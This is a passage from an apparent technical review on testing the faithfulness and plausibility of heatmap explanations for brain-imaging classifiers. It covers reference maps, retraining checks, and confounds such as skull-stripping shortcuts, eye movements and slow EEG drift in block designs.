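Keep-and-retrain reverses the procedure by deleting all but the highest-scoring inputs. A good heatmap should then preserve accuracy. In the heartbeat example, the channel with the signal alone still allows some prediction, but the empty channel allows none. Unlike ROAR, this test can therefore expose a suppressor, provided the researcher keeps few enough inputs. Hooker and colleagues found it much less useful for comparing methods on photographs, because nearly all the methods got similar results.

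Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*, used the test on fMRI scans of people at rest. Their three datasets, of 311 to 569 people, each contained healthy controls and patients with either autism, schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease. They reduced each scan to the activity of 53 brain networks over time and trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, to recognise the patients.

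The researchers kept the highest-scoring 5% of values in each person's data and set the rest to zero. They then calculated the correlation over time between every pair of brain networks and gave these correlations to a support vector machine, a simpler type of classifier. For all three disorders, the support vector machine distinguished patients from controls significantly better with the highest-scoring 5% than with a random 5%.

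A different classifier could use the highlighted data, which suggests that they contain real information about the diagnosis. But the random baseline was very weak. If each value has a 5% chance of being kept, two brain networks will both have a value at the same time point only 0.25% of the time. In a scan with 200 time points, that averages half a time point, too little to estimate a correlation. The highlighted values were often bunched together in time, at least in patients with schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, so they would have overlapped more between networks.

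The pattern of zeros may also have revealed the diagnosis. Each heatmap explained the class that the recurrent network had predicted for that person, so the patterns could differ systematically between patients and controls. Those differences would affect the correlations even if the values themselves were uninformative. A good check would be to shift each person's mask in time, which keeps the pattern but selects different data. If the support vector machine did just as well with the shifted masks, the highlighted moments would have no special importance.

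### Repeating the training

Another check is to retrain the network on the same data from different random starting weights and see whether the heatmap stays the same, since the new network may reach a different solution. Munroe and colleagues found that 62 of the 75 imaging studies in their review did not test the robustness of their explanations in this or any other way. One of the studies that did concluded that its maps were stable because maps from networks trained on two different datasets had a correlation of 0.59. That correlation leaves about two thirds of the variation in one map unexplained by the other.

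*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), published in *Medical Image Analysis* in June, makes the strongest case for this kind of test. It examined seven ways of scoring explanations, using eight attribution methods, several network designs, and structural scans from UK Biobank and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). It checked whether heatmaps with better scores also agreed more closely with three kinds of outside evidence: voxel-by-voxel comparisons of tissue volume, known associations with the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' judgements.

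Many widely used scores barely correlated with this evidence and often reflected the network's design more than the explanation's quality. Only robustness, which the study defines as stability across random training starts, did well throughout.

A simple calculation shows why stability might be informative. Suppose each run's map consists of a part common to all runs plus random noise. If the maps from two runs have a correlation of s, and the common part has a correlation of q with a reference map, then a single run's map has a correlation with the reference of

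q√s

With s = 0.25, a map's match with the reference can't exceed 0.5, however closely the common part matches it. With s = 0.81, the match can reach 0.9, but it is zero if the common part is unrelated to the reference. A map therefore has to be stable to match the reference well, but stability doesn't guarantee a good match.

An edge filter is perfectly stable because its output doesn't depend on the network. Networks that all learn the same confound will also produce similar maps. In the earlier multiple sclerosis example, each attribution method was stable, but their results contradicted each other.

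The outside evidence in the 2026 study also describes the brain rather than the network, so a heatmap that correctly shows the network's use of a suppressor would not match it. The study is good evidence that stability helps to identify anatomically plausible maps, but a low correlation with anatomy doesn't prove that the other scores fail to measure what they were designed to measure.

Choosing a model for its stability may also mean accepting worse performance. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* describes research on predicting cognition that found a trade-off between the reliability of feature weights and the model's performance.

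A map that changes between training runs may still be correct, because different runs can settle on different copies of a redundant signal. Averaging the maps would then highlight all the copies, correctly showing where the brain carries the signal but misrepresenting which copies each network uses.

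## Comparison with established neuroscience

Researchers who explain a classifier of real brain data usually check whether the heatmap highlights the regions they would expect. A dementia classifier's heatmap looks reassuring if it highlights the hippocampus, because that region tends to shrink in people with dementia. Researchers can turn this impression into a score by comparing the heatmap with a reference map, which shows where earlier studies, or a conventional analysis of the same scans, found a link with the disease or task.

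### How researchers make a reference map

A general linear model (GLM) map comes from a separate regression at each voxel. For one voxel,

y = Xβ + ε

where y is the voxel's signal over time, the columns of X describe when each condition occurred, β gives the estimated response to each condition, and ε is noise. To map the response to faces, a researcher subtracts the average response to the other pictures and tests at each voxel whether the difference is consistent across people.

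A GLM map leaves out voxels that are informative only in combination. It also includes the effects of anything else that differed between the conditions. If people moved their eyes more when they looked at faces, the regions that control eye movements would appear in the GLM map, and an accurate heatmap might highlight them too.

A meta-analysis pools published results. According to *SLIM-Brain* (2025), the Neurosynth database collects the papers that mention a term such as "ADHD". At each voxel, it compares the share of those papers that report activity there with the share in the whole database. NeuroQuery predicts a brain map from a written description, using 7,547 terms and 13,459 papers. Activation likelihood estimation (ALE) blurs each location that papers report and finds where the locations cluster more than chance would predict.

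These maps lose detail that matters for a heatmap. ALE starts from a list of points, so the size and shape of its regions depend partly on how much those points are blurred. Thomas and colleagues found that NeuroQuery could not reliably separate left-hand from right-hand movements, so they used one map of "hand" for both. A heatmap that put left-hand movement in the wrong hemisphere could then score as well as a correct one. *Peaks2Image*, a September 2026 paper on reconstructing brain maps from published coordinates, describes brain mapping as a "consensus-based science" and points out that a task studied in isolation can't show whether an activation is specific to the mental process of interest.

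The simplest reference is a list of regions from the literature. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) divided the brain with an atlas, added up the relevance scores in each region, and compared the highest-scoring regions with those that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's disease. Such a list doesn't specify how relevant each region should be, and it may be so long that a match is weak evidence. The regions that Böhle and colleagues describe as known to matter include parts of the temporal, frontal and parietal lobes. Siegel and colleagues' list of ageing regions had the same weakness.

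A list of brain regions to check is more useful if it also includes one that the explanation should not highlight. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* included the motor cortex as such a region because Alzheimer's disease affects it late.

### Nine methods and two kinds of reference

Thomas and colleagues compared nine attribution methods with GLM and NeuroQuery maps. They used the movement and picture-viewing experiments described earlier, with 44 people in each. They also used a third experiment, in which 58 people either felt heat on their forearm or looked at a photograph of an ex-partner or a friend. The networks distinguished the heat trials from the photograph trials with 89.3% accuracy.

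For each experiment, the team trained ten networks, varying the random initialization and the split between training and validation data. They computed a heatmap for every test trial and every network. They then combined the heatmaps across trials, networks and people, using nearly the same two-stage regression that had produced the GLM map, and measured the mutual information between the combined map and each reference.

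Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM matched the references best, followed by the gradient and SmoothGrad. The matches were weaker for input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLift and DeepLift SHAP, which averages DeepLift's scores over many baselines drawn from the data. The ordering was similar for individual people's maps. It also held when the team used ordinary correlation, which can detect a reversed map.

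An occlusion test gave the opposite result. The team set the highest-scoring voxels to zero, up to half the brain, and counted how many they had to remove before the network's accuracy fell to chance. Accuracy fell soonest with the five methods that had matched the references less well. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the more faithfully a method describes the network, the less its maps tend to look like established neuroscience.

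The maps for viewing faces illustrate the disagreement. Nearly all the methods highlighted the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces, although DeepLift SHAP highlighted only a small part of it. The GLM map also included parts of the superior temporal gyrus, the supramarginal gyrus and the precuneus. The gradient method, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation highlighted these areas too, and Guided GradCAM did so in part. The other methods mostly left them blank.

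### Does redundancy explain the trade-off?

Thomas and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the redundancy mentioned earlier, since a network may need only some of the voxels that respond. Suppose 100 voxels respond equally to faces and the network uses 20 of them. The GLM map shows all 100, so a perfect map of the network, which highlights only those 20, has a Dice overlap of just 0.33 with it. A map that wrongly highlighted all 100 would score 1.00.

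This explains why a faithful map can match the reference poorly. But it doesn't fully explain why the nine methods differed, because they all described the same networks. If a network completely ignores a voxel, changing it doesn't affect the output, so the gradient for that voxel is zero.

Thomas and colleagues add that the gradient shows every voxel the output is sensitive to, even voxels that contributed little on that trial. This seems a better explanation, because it allows maps of the same network to differ and still be accurate.

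The occlusion test may also exaggerate the trade-off. As explained earlier, replacing voxels with zero favours methods that multiply by the input. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps also used absolute values, so they ranked evidence against the correct answer as highly as evidence for it. Suppose the output for "face" is 3x₁ − 4x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so the output is 2. The gradient map ranks x₂ first, and deleting x₂ raises the output to 6. Input times gradient gives scores of 6 and −4, so it ranks x₁ first, and deleting x₁ lowers the output to −4. The gradient map therefore does worse on this test even though it describes the model correctly.

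Thomas and colleagues suggest using DeepLift SHAP to understand a network's decisions, or DeepLift or Integrated Gradients where DeepLift SHAP is impractical. To learn how mental states relate to brain activity, they suggest guided backpropagation for networks built from ReLUs and the gradient for others, because the explanations from these methods agree best with existing evidence.

The second recommendation is hard to accept. Anyone who has the scans can compute the GLM map without training a network. For this purpose, a heatmap is most useful where it differs from the GLM map, and choosing the method whose heatmaps most resemble that map makes such differences less likely to appear. Thomas and colleagues themselves doubt that many small decoding studies need a deep network.

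### Alzheimer's heatmaps and 77 earlier studies

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, applied the same idea to structural scans. They trained networks to distinguish 250 people with Alzheimer's disease from 252 controls, all from the ADNI study. The best network was right 87% of the time, compared with 81% for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which has one weight per voxel.

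The reference was an ALE map based on 77 voxel-based morphometry studies, which compare the amount of tissue in patients and controls at each voxel. The studies covered 3,817 people and reported 773 locations. Wang and colleagues averaged the heatmaps from all 502 scans, took absolute values, and measured the Dice overlap with the ALE map. They did the same with the SVM's weights.

They tried every map unsmoothed and with 16 amounts of smoothing, each at 50 thresholds, for a total of 850 combinations per map. The main result for each method is the best of the 850. The table shows these results alongside those from a test with planted signals, in which the team brightened the hippocampus in half of 10,000 artificial scans. They made one set of artificial scans from a single person's brain and another from 250 people's.

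| Map | Best Dice, Alzheimer's | Smoothing used | Best Dice, planted signal, one brain | Best Dice, planted signal, 250 brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.550 | 4 mm | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.540 | 8 mm | 0.593 | 0.763 |
| LRP | 0.502 | 7 mm | 0.581 | 0.766 |
| SVM weights | 0.479 | 12 mm | 0.694 | 0.744 |

Wang and colleagues defend the search by saying that nobody knows how much blur the published studies and the ALE procedure contain. This is a good reason to try several settings, but choosing the best one afterwards still inflates the scores. Fixing the blur in advance, for example at the width ALE uses, would have been a fairer test.

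The choice of smoothing affected the overlap more than the choice of method. It changed the overlap by up to 0.19 for Integrated Gradients, 0.18 for LRP, 0.16 for Guided GradCAM and more than 0.30 for the SVM, whereas the best and worst maps in the table differ by only 0.07. If those figures are gains over the unsmoothed maps, Guided GradCAM would have come first without smoothing, at about 0.38 against 0.36 for Integrated Gradients. The evidence for Integrated Gradients is therefore weak on the real scans. It is stronger on the artificial ones, where the method came first both times with little or no smoothing.

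Wang and colleagues also suggest that deep networks can produce more meaningful brain maps than linear models. But they explained the networks with attribution methods and the SVM with its raw weights, so the comparison changed both the model and the type of map. As the heartbeat example showed, weights can be large where there is no signal. The SVM beat both LRP and Guided GradCAM on the artificial scans from one brain. McClure and coauthors describe a similar contrast in fMRI, where some linear models gave good maps on synthetic data but non-linear networks gave better ones on real data.

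A follow-up paper, *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025), also reports the SVM's activation pattern, which had an overlap of only 0.363. This makes the result more puzzling, because an activation pattern is close to a voxel-by-voxel analysis and should match this reference better than the weights do, yet it did worse.

One possible reason is that an activation pattern depends on how much a voxel's brightness varies, while morphometry tests whether a difference is large compared with the variation between people. Voxels whose brightness varies a lot could then dominate the pattern even if they differ little between patients and controls. Whatever the reason, the overlap evidently depends on more than whether a map shows where the disease is.

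### How much agreement comes without learning the disease

The Dice scores from the Alzheimer's scans have no baselines, so it's hard to know whether 0.55 is good. Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) provide baselines for a similar comparison in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*. They trained networks on scans of 854 people with various types of dementia and 854 controls matched by age, sex and scanning site. They then averaged the LRP maps of correctly classified patients and compared the result with an ALE map using normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match.

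| Source of the LRP maps | Match with the ALE map | Drop in dementia prediction (AOPC) |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia classifier | 0.64 | 0.231 |
| Sex classifier | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Random weights | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Randomised images | 0.12 | −0.001 |

A network with random weights, which had learned nothing about dementia, reached a match of 0.40. The sex classifier did about as well. Much of the agreement must therefore come from something other than training on dementia, probably the anatomy that all aligned scans share. Without these comparisons, a study could have presented a match of 0.40 as support for its heatmaps.

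The dementia classifier's map matched better than the three baseline maps, and the difference grew when Leonardsen and colleagues kept only the highest-valued parts of each map. As they raised the threshold, overlap kept falling for the baseline maps but levelled off for the dementia map.

The last column shows the effect of hiding each map's highlighted parts of patients' scans from the dementia classifier. Only the dementia map had much effect, so this test separated it from the baselines far more clearly than the comparison with published studies did. That makes sense because the test measures what this particular network relies on, and we wouldn't expect a map from a sex classifier to show that.

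### Matching the reference by copying the input

Thomas and colleagues' GLM comparison has a further weakness, because the reference comes from the same kind of brain maps that the networks received as input. If an attribution method returned each trial's brain map unchanged, the regression that combines heatmaps across trials and people would produce almost exactly the GLM map. The method would probably score best in the comparison, even though its output would contain no information about the network.

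Copying the input can't explain the whole ranking. Input times gradient includes the input directly, yet its maps agreed with the GLM less than the gradient's did. Guided backpropagation, which had the highest agreement, is more suspect because it tends to reconstruct the input, although its maps did change considerably when the team scrambled the model's weights. Comparing the maps from the scrambled model with the GLM map, as Leonardsen and colleagues did for dementia, would show how much of the agreement didn't depend on what the model had learned.

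The problem is more severe in *SLIM-Brain*, which describes a large pretrained fMRI model. To check whether the model reflects established findings about a disease, the researchers gave it the disease's Neurosynth map as input and computed Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Every voxel where the map is zero must then score zero, whatever the model has learned, as with the black pixels in the earlier digit images. Where the map is strong, a moderate slope is enough to produce a high score. Some resemblance to the published findings is therefore guaranteed. Repeating the procedure with a scrambled model would show whether training increases that resemblance.

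### Expected regions and unexpected ones

Even a genuine match may not support the conclusion researchers draw from it. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Decoding and mapping task states of the human brain via deep learning*, trained a network on scans from 1,034 people to identify which of seven tasks a person was doing, and it was right 93.7% of the time. For five of the tasks, its guided backpropagation maps resembled the GLM maps. The team took this as a sign that the network relied on task-related activity rather than nuisance variables, such as responses to particular pictures or button-press patterns.

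But a GLM map can contain those responses too. When people moved their right hand, both maps highlighted the motor cortex and also visual areas on both sides of the brain. Visual cues told people which body part to move, so a network that identified the task from responses to the cues could still agree with the GLM map.

The team's other argument is better because it doesn't depend on a heatmap. The network also learned to distinguish an easy memory task from a harder one with 89% accuracy, even though both used the same kind of pictures.

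Disagreement with established neuroscience is just as hard to interpret, partly because conventional methods disagree with one another. *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* (Thomas, Heekeren and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network called DeepLight and explained it with LRP. The paper used Neurosynth to define the regions expected for bodies, faces, places and tools. It compared DeepLight with a GLM, a linear whole-brain model and a searchlight analysis, which trains a small classifier on each neighbourhood of voxels. For faces, the searchlight analysis missed the fusiform face area entirely, and none of the four methods found the left fusiform face area. A heatmap that missed the same area might have looked like a failed explanation.

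The team scored each person's maps with the F1 score, which equals the Dice overlap. DeepLight did best for bodies, faces and places, but the GLM and the searchlight did better than DeepLight for tools.

DeepLight's group maps also highlighted regions that the other methods had not. For faces, these were the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal pole, which research cited in the paper links to emotions in faces and to understanding other people's thoughts. For tools, the region was the temporoparietal junction, which cited research links to telling one's own actions from someone else's. The paper concludes that these roles "do not contradict" the result.

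The assessment counts a region outside the reference as a false positive in the F1 score, but describes the same region as a plausible finding in the text. The literature on brain function is so large that a researcher could probably find a suitable role for almost any region. A better test would be to predict the region's involvement in advance and check the prediction in new people.

*Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers* (Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reference built from the strongest associations could miss. The researchers used data on brain connectivity, meaning the strength of the links between pairs of regions, from more than 12,000 people in four datasets. They ranked the connections by how strongly each correlated with an outcome, such as a score for planning and self-control,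 then split the ranking into ten groups and trained a separate model on each.

In one dataset, predictions from the model using the strongest tenth of connections correlated at 0.33 with the true scores. The model using the sixth-strongest tenth, which shared no connections with the first, reached 0.31. In an independent dataset, the models using the first and ninth tenths reached 0.14 and 0.13. But the models drew on different brain networks. On average, the pattern of networks in one model explained only 13% of the variation in another's.

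Comparing heatmaps with a reference voxel by voxel or connection by connection would favour the model that used the strongest tenth of features. A heatmap that accurately described one of the other models would look wrong, even though that model predicted nearly as well. Adkinson and colleagues argue that researchers who interpret only the top features see the "tip of the iceberg".

This result needs some caution because all the predictions were weak, and connections in different groups may carry copies of the same signal or confound. With ridge regression, which handles correlated features better, accuracy fell from each group to the next. Even so, the ridge models trained on all the connections usually resembled one of the lower groups more than the top one. A reference map of the strongest associations may therefore describe even a good whole-brain model poorly.

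### The case for using outside evidence

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that agreement with prior knowledge provides no useful information about how a model works, because that knowledge doesn't depend on the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) warns against confusing a plausible explanation with a correct one.

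These are strong objections to using a reference map to test faithfulness, but they matter less when the claim is about the brain. A hospital that has trained a network on real patients has no planted signal to check against, and deleting voxels shows only what the network uses. Finding out whether that is a real sign of disease requires evidence from outside the network. A framework by Kohoutová and colleagues, summarised in *Identifying and Predicting Autism Spectrum Disorder Based on Multi-Site Structural MRI*, therefore makes biological plausibility the last of three stages, after testing the model's accuracy and identifying its important features. A September 2026 review, *Data-driven vestibular fMRI in PPPD and residual dizziness after BPPV*, also recommends checking plausibility, alongside sensitivity analyses and independent replication.

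A match with the reference is strong evidence for a heatmap only if wrong heatmaps rarely match. Suppose a heatmap is equally likely to be right or wrong about the brain, and a correct one would match the reference 80% of the time. If wrong heatmaps match 10% of the time, a match raises the probability that the heatmap is right from 50% to 89%. If they match 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 57%. Leonardsen and colleagues' random network suggests that wrong average maps of dementia may match quite often.

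Researchers can make a match more informative by testing a prediction that a generic map would rarely satisfy. Böhle and colleagues found that both LRP and guided backpropagation highlighted regions known to change in Alzheimer's disease, so the regions alone didn't distinguish the two methods. They then checked whether patients with a smaller hippocampus had more heat there. They did with LRP, where the correlation between heat and volume was −0.56. With guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.10 and not statistically significant. A fixed picture of the typical Alzheimer's brain could not produce the LRP result, because it would be the same for every patient.

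Guided backpropagation may still be accurate about the network despite this result. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every scan, so even a perfectly accurate gradient map would have no relationship with hippocampal volume. The result shows that LRP's maps contained information about individual patients. It is less clear whether that information came from the network or directly from the scan, since LRP's scores depend on the input.

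Leonardsen and colleagues tested their heatmaps against later diagnoses of dementia. They applied their networks to people with mild cognitive impairment, which sometimes develops into dementia, and reduced the heatmaps to four main patterns of variation. Three of the four were associated with who later developed dementia, and the heatmaps improved the forecast beyond the network's prediction alone. This test doesn't depend on whether a map looks familiar. It would be stronger with a comparison against four patterns taken from the raw scans, since the scans themselves may also predict decline.

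The effects of brain damage or stimulation could provide a better reference for claims about causes. The GLM and ALE maps in these studies show where activity or tissue differs between groups or conditions, which doesn't establish that a region is necessary for anything. If disrupting a region impairs face recognition, that is evidence that the region contributes to it. But this still wouldn't show which regions a classifier should use. For example, damage to the optic nerves can also stop people from recognising faces, even though those nerves carry information about everything a person sees.

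## Checking that the classifier uses brain signal and not an artefact

A heatmap can describe a classifier accurately, match published neuroscience and still mislead readers about the brain, because a confound may appear where they expect real signal. Suppose that people with dementia move more than controls during a scan. Movement blurs the thin cortex in the image, so a network could recognise patients by the blur. An accurate heatmap would then highlight the cortex, where readers expect to see signs of dementia. To test whether a network relies on such a confound, researchers can change the data and see whether the classifier still works.

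### Alzheimer's disease in black and white

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, ran this check on skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes everything outside the brain from the scan. They used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 controls of similar age and sex, all from the ADNI study.

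The team made eight versions of each scan, four showing the whole head and four showing only the brain. One version of each kind kept the original grey levels. For the others, they turned every voxel above a brightness threshold white and the rest black, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps shapes. They trained a small three-dimensional convolutional network on each version, up to 30 times with different data splits and starting weights. All of a person's scans stayed in the same part of the split.

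| Version of the scan | Whole head | Brain only |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey levels | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

These are average accuracies, and guessing would give 50%. Skull-stripping raised accuracy by about 10 points, and removing the grey levels from the stripped scans then lowered it by at most 3.5 points. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on brain contours introduced by the preprocessing. They call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues.

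The accuracy figures are good evidence that a network can reach about 80% from shape alone. But shape is not necessarily an artefact, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, which changes its outline and enlarges the ventricles. The team chose thresholds that preserved these changes. A network that detects shrinkage from the outline is using a real effect of the disease, even if it ignores subtler changes in the tissue.

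Skull-stripping also can't add information about a patient, because the software works out the brain's outline from the scan itself. It can only make existing information easier to find, by turning the soft border between brain and fluid into a sharp edge. In the whole-head column, converting the scans to black and white at the high threshold raised accuracy from 71% to 78%, although the conversion only discards information, so this network evidently learned better from simpler images. The team had also adjusted the network's design to suit the stripped scans, which put the whole-head scans at a disadvantage.

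The outline could still contain a confound. Software may misplace the brain's edge when a scan is blurred, and one group may have more blurred scans. The team had also warped every brain to fit a standard template, so the remaining differences in outline depend partly on where the warping was imperfect. One test would be to strip the skull from the test scans with different software. If accuracy fell sharply, the network probably depended on quirks of the original program.

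It is also unclear whether the network trained on grey levels used mainly the outline. Each version of the scans had its own network, and a network that can learn from shape alone may not rely on shape when it also has grey levels. Tinauer and colleagues compared the networks' LRP heatmaps. Relevance was concentrated at the edge of the brain, and the average correlation between heatmaps for the grey-level stripped version and the black-and-white stripped versions was 0.51 to 0.58. For the whole-head versions, it was only 0.08 to 0.23.

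The similarity between the heatmaps is weaker evidence than the accuracies. The team used an LRP rule that counts only positive contributions, and Siegel and colleagues' results suggest that such rules favour sharp, high-contrast borders in MRI. Skull-stripping creates a very sharp border, in the same place in all four stripped versions. The heatmaps for these versions might therefore look alike whatever the networks had learned. Heatmaps from networks with scrambled weights would show how much of the similarity comes from the border.

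### Classifiers that see only the eyes

With EEG and MEG, researchers can often record a suspected artefact separately. They can then train a second classifier on that recording alone, with the same labels and data splits as the main classifier. If the second classifier does better than chance, the artefact contains information about the labels that the main classifier could be using.

Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, found an eye-movement confound in their own MEG experiment. People briefly saw a striped pattern at one of three angles and had to keep it in mind for eight seconds. On some trials they also had to rotate it mentally. The classifier's results matched what a memory signal should produce. When people only remembered the pattern, the classifier gave the correct angle an average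 probability of about 37% throughout the delay, compared with 33% for guessing. When they rotated it, the probability of the original angle fell over time.

The team then trained the same kind of classifier on only the horizontal and vertical gaze position. It produced a similar pattern, although the result for simple remembering narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069). People had moved their eyes along the direction of the stripes by an average of only 0.23 degrees.

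A map of the brain would not have exposed the problem. The team had calculated activation patterns for the MEG classifier and traced them to their likely sources, which included the visual cortex at the back of the head, a very plausible place for a visual memory. But the visual cortex also responds when the eyes move, because the image on the retina moves too. The classifier may have been detecting real brain activity that reflected the position of a dot on the screen, not the remembered pattern. The map also showed apparent sources at the front of the brain, which could have been the eyes themselves.

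As a remedy, Mostert and colleagues trained a new classifier on separate blocks in which people watched patterns while doing an unrelated task. Gaze did not reveal the angle in those blocks. When they applied this classifier to the memory task, it detected the angle for a little over a second rather than the full eight.

An eye-only classifier can also do well when the main classifier doesn't depend on the eyes. In *EEG-based Decoding of Selective Visual Attention in Superimposed Videos*, Yao, De Swaef and colleagues (2024) showed 19 people two overlapping videos of performers and asked them to watch one. From 30 seconds of EEG, a decoder identified the correct video with a median accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Decoders using gaze speed and the timing of rapid eye movements reached 67.1% and 64.8%.

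Yao and colleagues then used linear regression to remove the eye signals from both the EEG and the measurements of motion in the videos, and fitted the decoder again. Average accuracy fell only from 62.7% to 61.6%. Decoding from electrodes at the back of the head was about as accurate as decoding from the whole cap, while accuracy declined for groups of electrodes closer to the eyes. Both results are evidence against the decoder relying on electrical interference from the eyes. They are weaker evidence against the problem that Mostert and colleagues describe, in which eye movements change the activity of the visual cortex, because linear regression may not remove that response.

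*Eccentricity Confound in EEG-based Visual Attention Decoding from Gaze-Fixated Neural Tracking* (2026) used a more direct test, in which 14 people kept their eyes still. Accuracy was lower than in free viewing but still significantly above chance, which suggests that earlier free-viewing results partly reflected real responses to the videos. But accuracy also fell as the moving objects got further from the centre of vision, so the decoder was sensitive to an object's position as well as to whether the person was attending to it.

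Average accuracy can hide a serious problem in a few participants. In *Impact of Stimulus Features on the Performance of a Gaze-Independent Brain-Computer Interface*, participants were supposed to shift their attention without moving their eyes. A classifier trained on electrodes beside the eyes averaged 63.0%, significantly below the EEG classifier, but it was right more than 90% of the time for two participants. *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain* checks for this kind of problem by dividing 26 people into two groups according to how well their eye signals predicted their choices. If anything, MEG decoding was weaker in the group whose eye signals were more predictive, so eye movements probably don't explain the decoding.

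If a classifier given only eye data fails, this helps rule out an eye artefact only if the data captures the relevant behaviour. In *Classification of Eye Fixation Related Potentials for Variable Stimulus Saliency*, people searched a screen for targets. Classifiers scored 0.51 to 0.54, close to chance, using signals from electrodes near the eyes, 0.62 to 0.67 using EEG, and 0.65 to 0.72 using eye-tracker features. The way people looked at targets was therefore informative, but the electrical artefact was nearly useless to a classifier.

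### Muscles and head movement

The same control works for muscles and head movement. A researcher can train a classifier on electrodes over the jaw and neck, or on a motion sensor attached to the head. In fMRI, the researcher can use the scanner software's estimates of head position instead.

In *Sitting and standing intention can be decoded from scalp EEG*, the researchers wanted to detect the intention to stand up or sit down before the person moved. They used leg-muscle recordings to discard periods of movement, left out electrodes at the front, sides and back of the head, and cleaned the rest with an algorithm that removes unusually large signals. These are sensible precautions, but leg recordings can't show whether people tense their necks as they prepare to stand. A classifier trained only on neck-muscle recordings could have tested this.

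### Cleaning the data and training again

Researchers can also remove the artefact and train a new classifier. In *Assessing the impact of artifact correction and artifact rejection*, Zhang and Luck (2025) did this for a wide range of EEG experiments, using simple classifiers instead of deep networks. They removed blinks with independent component analysis, which separates a recording into sources so that unwanted ones can be subtracted. They then discarded trials that still contained very large voltages.

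Removing blinks alone did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the 15 cases examined. Removing blinks and also discarding trials using typical cutoffs raised accuracy slightly in two cases and lowered it slightly in one, an experiment that compared brain responses after correct answers and mistakes. Zhang and Luck had previously found that people blink differently after mistakes, so the higher accuracy before correction may have come partly from blinks rather than brain signal.

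Discarding trials can reduce accuracy simply by leaving less data. *Evidence for confounding eye movements under attempted fixation and active viewing* reports that decoding of a pattern's angle got worse after trials with eye movements were removed. This may have happened because the classifier had been using the eye movements or because it had less data. A good control is to discard the same number of trials at random. Zhang and Luck did this and found that accuracy was slightly lower than when they discarded the noisy trials.

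Unchanged accuracy after cleaning is harder to interpret. The cleaning may have been incomplete, as it was for Mostert and colleagues, even though they had used independent component analysis to remove eye movements. Retraining also has the weakness described earlier for redundant voxels, because the new classifier may use a brain response that the original one did not use while it could rely on blinks. Testing the original classifier on the cleaned data would help to reveal this, although its accuracy might also drop because the cleaned data differ from its training data.

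Heatmaps can help reveal an artefact when it has a recognisable location. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal describe earlier work that clustered GradCAM maps to look for artefacts. The decoders learned from artefacts that were left in the EEG, but did not depend on artefacts when the researchers had cleaned it.

### The dispute over block designs

Some confounds have no particular location. EEG changes slowly over a session as electrodes dry, skin potentials drift and people get tired, so recordings made close together resemble each other. If all the examples of a class come from the same few seconds, a network can learn the time of recording instead of the class.

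This possibility caused a long dispute about a 2017 study by Spampinato and colleagues. Six people looked at 2,000 photographs from 40 classes, such as pandas, for half a second each. All 50 photographs of a class appeared in one block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. A network identified the class from the EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The training and test data contained different photographs but came from the same blocks.

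In *Training on the test set?*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) reran the released code on the released data and got 93.7% accuracy. Accuracy was still 92.9% when they used only one millisecond of EEG from a random moment in each trial. This is suspicious, because the brain's response to a picture develops over time and a single moment should contain much less information. When they trained on five people and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to chance.

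They also made new recordings of one person, with the classes either grouped or randomly mixed. With mixed classes, every classifier performed at chance. They then gave each mixed block an arbitrary label, so that the label depended only on when the person had seen a picture. Some classifiers identified these labels almost perfectly. The best accuracy was still 47.7% after they filtered out slow changes in the signal.

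In their reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) accepted that slow drift had inflated the original accuracy. With better filtering, their best network still reached about 50%. They argued that Li and colleagues had caused much of the problem themselves by recording for more than 23 minutes without a reported break, which probably made the participant stop paying attention. The original sessions had lasted about four minutes.

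Palazzo and colleagues repeated the test with mixed classes and arbitrary labels. The table compares their results for one network with the figures they quote from a later version of the critique. Both teams trained on one person's data at a time and used the same filter.

| Presentation and labels | Li and colleagues' recordings | Palazzo and colleagues' recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by class, real labels | 53.4% | 33.5% |
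| Mixed classes, arbitrary block labels | 53.3% | 19.6% |

Drift was clearly weaker in the second set of recordings, but 19.6% is hard to call negligible when the labels were meaningless. Palazzo and colleagues compare such results with a chance level of 2.5%. By their description, however, the mixed recording had 1,000 pictures in blocks of 50, which makes 20 blocks and a chance level of 5%, so the result is about four times chance.

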